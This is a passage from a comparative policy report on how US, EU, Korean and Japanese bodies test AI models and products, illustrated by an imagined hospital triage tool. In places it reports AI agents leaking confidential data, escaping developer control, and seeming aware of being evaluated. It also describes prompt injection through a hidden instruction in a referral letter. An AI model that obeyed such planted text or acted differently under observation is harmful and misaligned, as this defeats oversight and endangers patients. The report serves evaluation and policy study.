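Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that it produces results quickly and gives the government access to people who understand the models. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this argument. OpenAI had an interest in finding the flaws, and its engineers could work with the testers without lawyers checking every answer. A small agency can also change its tests as soon as the technology changes, while a legal requirement may take years to amend. The AI companies value the arrangement, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

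This cooperation works best when the company wants to know what the tests will find, and is less reliable when a bad result would delay a profitable release or embarrass the company. OpenAI's agreement with the centre did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests. Compulsory testing might not have prevented it either, but an outside body with the right to inspect the company's test environment could have looked for the weakness beforehand.

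The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the centre also runs its own tests. But the public usually sees only what the companies publish, so the objection is mostly right about the evidence available to customers and researchers.

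Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think a closer connection to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

With a larger budget and direct access to the president, CAISI could run better tests but have less freedom to publish the results. Two directors left within about three months, which shows how vulnerable it already is. Obernolte's bill could make CAISI harder to abolish, but a law would protect the centre's findings only if it also specified who decides whether to publish them.

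### Proposals for mandatory testing

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a much stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). By law, developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

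The imagined company could no longer refuse a test because it wanted to launch the following week. Evaluators inside the laboratory could see how its staff had tested the model, including that they stopped each attempt after an hour. The evaluators could also raise concerns during training, which is earlier than the centre usually gets involved and would cover models that the company never sells.

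The main obstacle would probably be capacity rather than time. The centre and its British partner published preliminary results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and the fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 took a month, so tests of that kind would fit into 60 days. But several companies may finish models in the same month, and evaluators who work inside laboratories are needed all year. A centre with $10 million could not do this work for every leading developer, so Congress would have to enlarge it, create another body or rely on private evaluators.

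If private evaluators did the testing, a company that chose and paid its own could avoid a strict evaluator by hiring a more lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to handle evaluators' accreditation and funding, which would weaken the financial tie between a developer and its testers. The clearinghouse could complement a legal duty to test, but without such a duty a company could still decline to be tested.

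David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a start-up can. A law could reduce the problem by covering only the most advanced models, which few start-ups can afford to train. The political obstacle would be harder to overcome. Trump has so far preferred self-policing, and the law would need his signature unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto.

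## Korea: the AI Safety Institute and the AI Basic Act

Korea has an AI law and an institute that tests models, but the Ministry of Science and ICT holds the powers under the law. The institute can test a model only if the public can use it or the developer grants access.

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory under the science ministry. The AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026.

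### The institute

According to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, the institute evaluates the risks of AI, researches ways to reduce them and represents Korea in work with similar bodies abroad. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. The institute also advises companies and supports government policy.

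The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, Asia Business Daily reported in *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim, who is still the director, said at the opening that the institute was not a regulator.

In September 2026, the institute's evaluation office had seven staff, six of whom tested models and one of whom dealt with law and standards. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reported these staffing figures from data that the ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of parliament. The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million. The British institute's is nearly 14 times as large.

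The Korean institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office doubts that these are enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters.

Unlike its American and British counterparts, the institute has kept its original name. Its status has not changed either, and Lee wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act to give it legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. That could help it recruit specialists, and would separate it from ETRI, which itself develops AI technology.

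The Act gives the institute a firmer legal basis than the American centre has. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate the institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. But the article does not give the institute a right to demand a model from a company.

### Duties for the largest models

The AI Basic Act sets out duties on transparency, the safety of the most advanced models, and high-impact AI, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes these three sets of duties as separate tracks.

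Article 32 contains the safety duties. A company must itself identify, assess and reduce a large model's risks throughout the model's life, have a system for dealing with incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

The Act leaves the threshold to be set by an enforcement decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as 10^26 operations of training compute. Compute may not be the only criterion, because a draft ministry notice combined this figure with risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

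The threshold is ten times the EU's 10^25. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, falls between the two. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, its training compute was:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the Korean one. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

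The ministry does not appear to publish a list of models above the threshold, and most developers keep their training compute secret. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put it well above the threshold. Some newer American models have probably passed it too. Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao, has only about 10 billion parameters and is far below it. Article 32 therefore probably matters more to foreign companies than to Korean ones for now.

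### Duties for high-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 apply to AI in areas where a mistake could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, including healthcare and recruitment. A company responsible for such a system must have a plan for protecting users, make sure a person can supervise the system and intervene, and document its safety measures. It must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

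The emergency department triage tool would probably count as high-impact AI in Korea. If it ran on a model above the compute threshold, the rules for such models could also be relevant, since one system can fall under both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

### What the ministry can order

| | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
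| Information | Can demand documents and data | Can ask for them |
| Inspection | Can investigate on site | Needs the company's agreement |
| Model testing | Has no legal channel for obtaining unreleased models | Tests public models, or others if the company agrees |
| After a bad result | Can order a correction or suspend a service | Can advise the company and the government |
| Penalty | Can impose a fine | None |

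The list of the ministry's powers comes mainly from AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, a secondary account. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, confirms that the ministry can issue corrective and suspension orders.

Suppose the imagined American company sells its model in Korea, and the institute finds that the public version can break into a corporate network. The institute can tell the company and the ministry. If the company has broken the Act, the ministry can order it to correct the problem. But if the public version refuses the test tasks, the institute, unlike the European Commission, cannot make the company provide a version without safeguards.

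The institute's director described the same division of labour in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. He said the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions.

#### Fines and the grace period

The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The imagined developer, with its turnover of €10 billion, takes in that much in about a minute, whereas the EU could fine it up to €300 million. An order to suspend a service would be a far greater threat to the developer than the Korean fine.

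Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* says the authorities will prefer corrective orders and will fine companies that keep breaking the rules. AlgeriaTech also lists fines for failing to inform users or to appoint a representative in Korea. A company that assesses its model's risks badly would normally receive an order first and risk a fine only if it ignored it.

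The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for these fines, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials have said they may extend it, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

AlgeriaTech writes that the ministry has postponed only the fines, but the International Trade Administration reports that it is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The trade agency's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is right, the ministry can still issue orders but will rarely gather the evidence it needs to do so.

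### Testing after release

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. That is about one every 12 days, so most of the evaluations were probably fairly standardised. The institute published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but almost none of the results.

The ministry confirmed to Money Today that all 42 evaluations took place after release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). It did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce testing before release.

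The institute has tried to work more closely with the leading developers. It signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026 to share evaluation methods and to use the institute's Korean-language data to test for safety problems and false answers. The ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June. The Anthropic agreement covers adversarial testing of AI agents and misuse in Korean.

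These agreements do not seem to have solved the problem of access. In November, Kim still described pre-release access to models as a future task, and said companies do not invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to. He hopes to get access through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

#### A Korean model

The institute's best-known evaluation of a Korean model covered Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. It conducted the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, and the ministry published the results in December 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3.

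This comparison is weak because both foreign models dated from the first seven months of 2024 and their developers had since released newer ones. A Korean company choosing a model in December 2025 would have wanted to know how Kanana compared with the newer models.

Korea still has a good reason to run its own tests. Kim points out that the same model can be safe in English and less safe in Korean, so foreign results may not apply to Korean users. The institute has also evaluated models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, and has helped Kakao and the National Assembly assess AI before deployment.

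#### Agents that leak data

The institute ran its most detailed published test jointly with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents reveal confidential information during ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to trick them.

Each institute designed six tasks. In one of the Korean tasks, an agent passes a new customer's details to two outside partners. The partner that registers the contract must not see the customer's name or address, and the partner that delivers the goods must not see the contract or payment status. The agent must read the company's rules, check whether the customer is a VIP, and write a different message to each partner.

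The two institutes ran all 12 tasks on three unnamed models, two closed and one with public weights. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model, which makes:

2 × 12 × 3 × 10 = 720 runs

A fourth model played the human user and graded each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for the task. Some questions covered correctness, such as whether the agent had sent the delivery request, and others covered safety, such as whether the message contained an unmasked phone number. The grader examined everything the agent did, since an agent can leak a password in an email and then give its user a harmless summary.

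The share of runs in which an agent met every criterion, for both correctness and safety, was low:

| Model | Korean institute's runs | Singapore institute's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 18% | 19% |
| B (closed) | 33% | 48% |
| C (public weights) | 23% | 21% |

These percentages combine the two sets of tasks and leave out 17 Singaporean runs that reached the limit on their length.

The agents did much better on individual criteria, meeting 80% to 100% of those for safety. Both results can hold because small error rates compound. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

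Agents could complete a task correctly without doing it safely. One task was to copy a software configuration from a private repository to a public one, leaving out the passwords and keys in the files. Models A and B met all the correctness criteria, but no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of runs. A company that checked only whether the new configuration was complete would have missed the safety failures.

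The choice of test environment also affected the scores. On the six Singaporean tasks, Model B met every criterion in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of Korea's. It had a perfect safety score in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so the difference came from how well it completed the tasks.

Two institutes that had agreed on the tasks, models and criteria still got quite different scores. This is a problem for one of the Korean institute's main goals. Kim wants other countries to recognise Korean results, so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

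The test has other limits. Baek and colleagues found that the automatic grader sometimes assessed events incorrectly, and that some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. Because the models are anonymous, a company cannot use the results to choose between them. The detailed method is more useful, since a company could adapt the tasks and criteria to test its own agents.

#### Publishing the results

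The report on agents was practically the first in which the institute gave detailed figures. 이 (2026) writes in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*, another ZDNet Korea report, that the institute's caution about publishing had led some people to question what it was achieving. People in the industry suspected it did not want to reveal how far Korean models were behind foreign ones.

Kim said in June that the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company objected, and might keep some models anonymous. A company can therefore still keep a bad result private. The ministry argues that governments very rarely publish evaluations of named commercial models, but that Korea did so with Kanana.

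The institute has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share, where a misbehaving agent could not reach outside systems. It plans to open a website early in 2027 where people can report harm from AI.

### Objections and proposed changes

Companies objected to the law before it took effect. Comments during the consultation on the decree, which ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025, focused on definitions, transparency, the safety duties and high-impact AI. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It has since published guidelines and opened a help desk. Six months after the law took effect, companies still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, according to the newspaper Edaily.

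Others consider the law too weak. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its reach. Korean human rights groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, object that the law mainly protects "users", which often means the hospital or bank that uses an AI system rather than the patient or loan applicant it affects.

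The government defends its approach as "minimum regulation" that gives companies time to adapt. This is a reasonable argument for a short grace period, especially for small companies that do not know whether the law covers them. It is less convincing for the few developers whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff.

Members of parliament proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reported. They pull in different directions:

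- Kim Seong-won's bill would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun's would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.
- Jeon Jong-deok's would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work or manage employees.
- Kim Woo-young's would remove the duty to label content when AI has only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction.

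The first bill could matter most for testing, because it would let the government act on a dangerous model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the government would need evidence of what models can do to designate the right ones. The institute would need earlier access to models and more than six evaluators to provide that evidence.

In September, a working group began drafting changes to the Act, ZDNet Korea reported. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). A separate law will cover defence and national security, which the Act does not.

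## Japan: the AI Safety Institute and testing by guidance

Japan relies on companies to test their own AI products and gives them testing guides and a free tool. The country's AI law sets no fines. In March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute, which writes the guides, was still planning to build its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

### The institute

The institute opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The agency comes under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies, including those responsible for health, defence and policing, take part in the institute's work, along with five technical bodies such as the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy, and the institute's director chairs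 the committee that assesses its projects (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

The institute researches AI safety for the government, develops evaluation methods and standards, connects Japanese companies and researchers, and works with similar bodies abroad. Its broad membership lets the health ministry, for instance, contribute to guidance on medical AI. But the institute admits in the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that it is a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

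The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive of the insurance group Sompo. This matters little while the institute mainly writes guides, but it could become a conflict of interest if the institute started to evaluate products that Sompo uses or insures.

In March 2026, the institute had about 30 staff, some part-time. The Cabinet Office gives the institute's budget as 380 million yen, from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It compares this with the £100 million (about 20 billion yen) that the British institute started with. The British sum is more than 50 times as large, but it was initial funding, and the Japanese figure may leave out the salaries of staff on loan from other bodies.

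The government agrees that this is too little. METI, the industry ministry, wrote in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), its plan to strengthen the institute, that weak staffing and funding had left the institute unable to do its job properly. In December 2025, the cabinet's first AI Basic Plan had called for the institute to double its staff immediately, to about 60 people, and to evaluate AI models itself. Three months later the institute still had about 30 people, which it blamed on a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay.

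The cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the quick revision to new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and says the government wants to work with foreign agencies and AI developers against cyberattacks. The plan is also meant to speed up the use of AI agents, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

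The institute had already signed an agreement with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists the agreement's main subjects as sharing information on evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on future technology. The list does not include access to unreleased models.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. As its full name suggests, its main purpose is to promote the research, development and use of AI. An overview from Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) sets out what the government does under the Act:

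- draw up a basic plan and guidelines that fit international norms;
- collect information and investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests;
- give companies and the public guidance, advice and information.

Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

Suppose a hospital in Osaka uses the triage tool, the tool ranks an elderly patient too low, and the patient dies. Under Article 16 of the Act, the government can investigate, advise the company to correct the tool and warn other hospitals. It cannot use the Act to fine the company or order it to withdraw the tool. A public warning could seriously damage a company that sells only to hospitals, perhaps more than Korea's small fines would.

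The institute plans to give technical support to Article 16 investigations. In this case, it could help find out whether the tool often misjudges elderly patients. However, its examples are deepfakes and copyright infringement, so it may not intend this support for medical cases.

Other laws still apply. If the triage tool is a medical device, the health ministry has powers over it under the law on medicines and medical devices, and the patient's family can sue for damages. The AI Promotion Act leaves the largest gap where no other law gives a regulator power over the product. A tool that only ranks patients could fall into this gap if it did not count as a medical device.

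### The evaluation guide

The institute published its guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. It added checks for images in March 2025 and for AI agents in July 2026. For the second revision, its researchers collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, according to the institute's summary of the guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026).

The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems built on large language models. The people who manage a system's development or supply normally do the evaluation. The institute also recommends involving experts from inside or outside the company who did not work on the product, because they are more objective.

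Companies should repeat the evaluation as the product develops. In the triage example, the model company would first check its training data and then the model. The triage company would check the whole tool before supplying it to hospitals and again while they use it, since a change to the model or to a connected database can alter the results.

The guide has ten "perspectives" for all language-model systems and an eleventh for agents. The table applies them to the triage tool, with checks adapted from the current guide's examples to fit an emergency department.

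| Perspective | What a tester could check in the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Notes about a poisoning do not lead the tool to explain how to make the poison, and it does not describe patients offensively |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | The reasons it gives match the notes and contain no invented symptoms; nurses know that the ranking comes from AI |
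| Fairness and inclusion | A patient's nationality does not change the ranking, and every nurse can understand the output |
| Addressing high-risk use and unintended use | Normal use does not endanger patients, and the tool refuses tasks it was not designed for, such as choosing a drug dose |
| Privacy protection | Nobody can identify a patient in the training data, even by combining several answers |
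| Ensuring security | An instruction hidden in a referral letter, such as "rank this patient first", has no effect |
| Explainability | The nurse can see which entries in the notes led to the ranking |
| Robustness | The same notes produce the same ranking each time, and spelling mistakes do not change it |
| Data quality | The training data is accurate, has a recorded origin and includes enough patients of different ages |
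| Verifiability | Logs and technical documents let an investigator reconstruct a mistake |
| Observation and control (agents only) | If the tool can call doctors by itself, it has only the permissions it needs, records its actions, and lets staff stop it |

The perspectives overlap, and a tester can learn more by combining them. Suppose a tester enters 1,000 old notes twice, changing only the patient's sex, in cases where sex should make no medical difference. The ranking changes for 30 patients. The tester enters the same notes twice without changing anything, and the ranking changes for 20 patients. Much of the apparent effect of sex could therefore be inconsistency, which is a robustness problem. But if 28 of the 30 changes rank the patient lower as a woman, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the tool would probably be unfair to women.

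The guide sets no limit for either figure, so the company has to decide for itself whether 3% is acceptable. For several measures, such as how offensive or readable the output is, the guide only tells testers to make sure the score shows no problem.

The guide has no separate perspective for the under-triage rate, the share of urgent patients ranked too low. The rate fits best under high-risk use, where testers check that the system does not endanger life even when people use it as intended. A company that worked through the example checks without adding medical ones could miss it.

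The guide also concentrates on direct effects on the "end user", here the nurse. It covers patients mainly as "stakeholders", whose safety and rights a high-risk system should protect. The institute suggests the EU's AI Act as one reference for judging whether a use is high-risk. The triage company could therefore find its product on the EU's list and prepare for the European requirements at the same time, although Japanese law does not require it to.

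Besides testing the output, the institute recommends reviewing how the company manages risk, for instance whether staff know whom to call when the tool fails and who has the authority to switch it off. For agents, it expects some problems to get past built-in safeguards, so it recommends that testers deliberately trigger a fault to see whether staff notice it and can stop the agent.

### Red teaming and the evaluation tool

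The institute published a second guide, on red teaming, in September 2024. In March 2025 it added a worked exercise in which testers attacked a system that looks up documents before it answers. According to the guide's official page, the exercise explains each step in enough detail for a company without experience to follow.

The process has three parts, which an annex by the Japan AI Safety Institute describes. The triage company could use them as follows:

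1. **Planning and preparation.** It appoints a red team, sets a budget, decides whether to hire outsiders and prepares a test environment. It also agrees whom the team should alert if something goes wrong.
2. **Planning and conducting attacks.** The team starts with a harm, such as a patient jumping the queue, and works out how someone could cause it. It then hides instructions in a referral letter, enters the letter and records what the tool does.
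3. **Reporting and improvement.** The team reports its findings, and the company decides what to fix.

The team should attack the system in the form customers will use, because a tool may follow the hidden instruction even if its underlying model does not. For a hospital, it would be sensible to test a full copy of the system without involving real patients.

The third part of the institute's method is software. Companies struggled to turn the guides into test questions, so in September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with its own datasets. The code is public, and companies can adapt it to their products. The tool cannot cover everything, and the institute recommends combining it with red teaming and other methods.

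Japanese test data is also scarce. In October 2025 the institute started a project to develop Japanese safety benchmarks. The progress report *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）* (大塚, 築地 and 長谷川, 2026) describes how one of the project's groups translated foreign test sets, had specialists correct the translations and compared real models' answers in Japanese and English. The group regards this as a first step towards writing its own Japanese tests for agents. Translated questions can show whether a model is less safe in Japanese, but they will miss risks specific to Japan.

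### Sector projects

In March 2025, the institute set up a working group to try out AI safety evaluation in particular industries. More than 30 organisations take part, in four subgroups:

- healthcare;
- robotics;
- data quality;
- conformity assessment, which means checking a product against set requirements.

The subgroups choose real uses of AI, evaluate them and write guides and reports for the industry on what they learn. They are the closest Japanese equivalent to the EU's testing facilities, but they develop methods that a whole industry can use, whereas a TEF tests one company's product under a contract. The healthcare subgroup's work could show the triage company which tests hospitals consider important, but the company would have to arrange its own trial in an emergency department.

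The institute's annual report describes how the subgroups work but not what their evaluations found, so it is difficult to tell whether the healthcare subgroup has improved any product.

The conformity assessment subgroup could have the largest effect in the long run. It is studying how AI could be certified, and institute staff help write the international standards that certificates would be based on. If Japanese hospitals began to ask for such a certificate, the triage company would have a strong commercial reason to seek testing even without a legal duty.

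### Do companies use the guidance?

The best evidence comes from a task force that the institute set up in October 2025 to improve its evaluation tool. Its members include Fujitsu, NEC, Microsoft and several companies in the NTT group. They tried the tool and discussed what kept companies from evaluating AI safety. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists the problems they found:

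- There are no clear thresholds, so staff lack confidence when they decide whether a system is safe enough.
- The financial return on safety work is hard to measure, which makes it hard to get a budget.
- The tool has too few ready-made datasets for different uses.
- Attack methods change quickly, and keeping up takes people and money.

About 100 people attended the task force's public meeting in February 2026. These figures show interest among large technology companies, but they are little evidence of ordinary use. The task force's members joined because they already cared about AI safety, and a company that tries a tool may not test every product with it. The institute does not appear to publish how many companies use its guides or how many have changed a product because of them.

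The government has a reason to avoid heavy rules. Only 55% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work in 2024, compared with 91% in the United States and 90% in Germany, according to survey figures in *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a presentation for the Cabinet Office. If companies already hesitate to use AI, strict duties could discourage them further. The institute could also add its checks for agents without waiting for parliament to amend a law.

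However, the task force's findings weaken the argument that fewer rules lead to more use, because its members warned that the lack of clear thresholds could delay the adoption of generative AI. A manager who does not know how safe a triage tool has to be may decide not to buy one. A clear minimum would make that decision easier, even if meeting it raised the supplier's costs.

Guidance has the same weakness as voluntary testing in the United States. A careless triage company can skip the tests, and the hospital may not find out until a patient is harmed. The institute also cannot inspect the most advanced models without their developers' consent.

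Courts and customers could give the guidance more force without new penalties. Experts interviewed for the task force recommended letting companies use their evaluation results as evidence of reasonable care. If the Osaka patient's family sued, the triage company could then show the court what it had tested, and a company that had tested nothing would be in a weaker position. Hospitals could also demand the results before buying.

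Both would work better if the institute defined a good result. The task force has proposed separate minimum and recommended standards for different levels of risk. It describes the minimum standards as "mandatory" but has not said who would enforce them.

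## The institutions compared

"Unknown" in the table marks facts that an institution does not appear to publish.

| | AI Office | TEFs | United States: CAISSI | Korea: AI Safety Institute | Japan: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act and a 2024 Commission decision | EU grants | No law of its own; NIST's general authority | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Unknown; older than the AI Promotion Act |
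| Host body | European Commission | Hospitals, universities and research institutes | NIST, in the Commerce Department | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Subjects of testing | General-purpose models and some AI systems | Products of companies that apply | Models of developers that agree; models with public weights | Korean and foreign models | Few so far; companies test their own products |
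| Stage of testing | After release; earlier access is legally uncertain | Before sale, at readiness levels 6 to 8 | Before and after release | After release | Throughout development, by the company |
| Access | Can demand weights, source code and internal access | Whatever the developer brings | Whatever the developer agrees to, or public weights | Public versions, or more if the developer agrees | No right of access |
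| Power to compel | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | None | None | None; the science ministry can give orders and impose fines | None; the government can investigate and advise |
| Publication of results | No evaluation announced; no duty to publish | Success stories with few figures | At least five reports on Chinese models since June 2025, none on American ones | Models' names and test subjects, but few results | Guides and a tool, but few results |
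| Staff | 145, including 38 in the AI Safety unit | Unknown | Unknown | 7 in the evaluation office; total unknown | About 30, some part-time |
| Budget | Annual figure unknown; €46.5 million to set up | Over €220 million for 2023–2027 | $10 million a year | 8.9 billion won (about $6 million) for 2026 | 380 million yen from a supplementary budget |

The budgets are hard to compare because the AI Office's figure is the setup funding that Araujo, Fort and Guest list in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), while the TEFs' money pays for equipment as well as staff. Even so, the TEFs receive about €44 million a year, more than twice as much as the three national institutes combined. The three countries may pay for product trials through other programmes.

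The American centre is small for its task. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Jay Obernolte, whose bill would establish the centre in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### A new model from an American laboratory

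The imagined American company plans to release its next model in all four jurisdictions on 1 March 2027. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, above both the EU and Korean thresholds. The public version refuses to attack computer networks, but without its safeguards the model can break into a corporate network by itself.

**United States.** American agencies could test the model first. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second route for testing, alongside the centre's voluntary agreements. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

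If a model meets the classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the model's first release to "trusted partners", which are selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get it early (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The details are unclear because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

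The centre could also test the model before release if it had an agreement with the company. If either test went badly, the company could add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. The company might not learn the details of the classified test, since the NSA's director decides when to share these assessments with developers.

**EU.** The company must do its own assessment of the model and send the AI Office a Model Report by 1 March. If the Office trusts the company, it can instead send an interim version by that date and the full report by 22 March. Once the model is on the market, the Commission can demand a version without safeguards, evaluate it and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

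If the American centre had told the company about the break-ins, the company could hardly leave them out of its European risk assessment. However, the code of practice lets a company redact what national security law requires it to keep secret, which could include the NSA's results, so the AI Office might have to discover the same danger independently.

In Korea, the company must assess the model's risks and report the results to the science ministry. The AI Safety Institute would probably test the public version after 1 March and see it refuse. The ministry could suspend the service if it found a breach of the law, but the institute's test would give the ministry little reason to look for one.

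In Japan, no public body has to test the model. The AI institute could ask for access, and if the model harmed someone, the government could investigate and advise the company to restrict it.

The earliest tests would therefore take place in the country with no general power to act on the results, and the EU, which would have that power, might not start testing until customers were already using the model.

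### The hospital triage tool

Suppose the small Belgian company wants to start selling its triage tool in January 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules apply. The table is for a tool that only ranks patients and is not a medical device.

| | Before sale | If the tool endangers patients after sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The company checks the tool against the AI Act's requirements and can pay a TEF to test it | A national authority can order the company to correct or withdraw the tool |
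| United States | The company and its customers decide what to test | Hospitals can stop using the tool |
| Korea | The company must document its safety measures and make sure a person can intervene | The science ministry can order a correction or suspend the service |
| Japan | The company can follow the institute's evaluation guide | The government can investigate, advise the company and warn other hospitals |

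Patients could also sue for damages in all four places.

The three national institutes would probably never test this tool. The American centre concentrates on national security, the Korean institute mainly evaluates models, and the Japanese one expects companies to do their own testing. The AI Office would not supervise the tool either if the tool ran on another company's model.

An outside test before sale would most likely take place at a TEF. If CETIC found in the summer of 2027 that the tool ranked 12% of urgent elderly patients too low, the company could improve the tool without telling anyone else. The tool would have to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement before the company could lawfully sell it in the EU in January, but the company itself would decide whether it did.

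Medical-device law could change this if the tool also gave clinical guidance, because the US Food and Drug Administration might then regulate it as a device. The agency reviews many devices before sale and can order recalls. A small company's hospital software could then face stricter federal control than a model that can break into corporate networks.

### Is the AI Office an AI safety institute?

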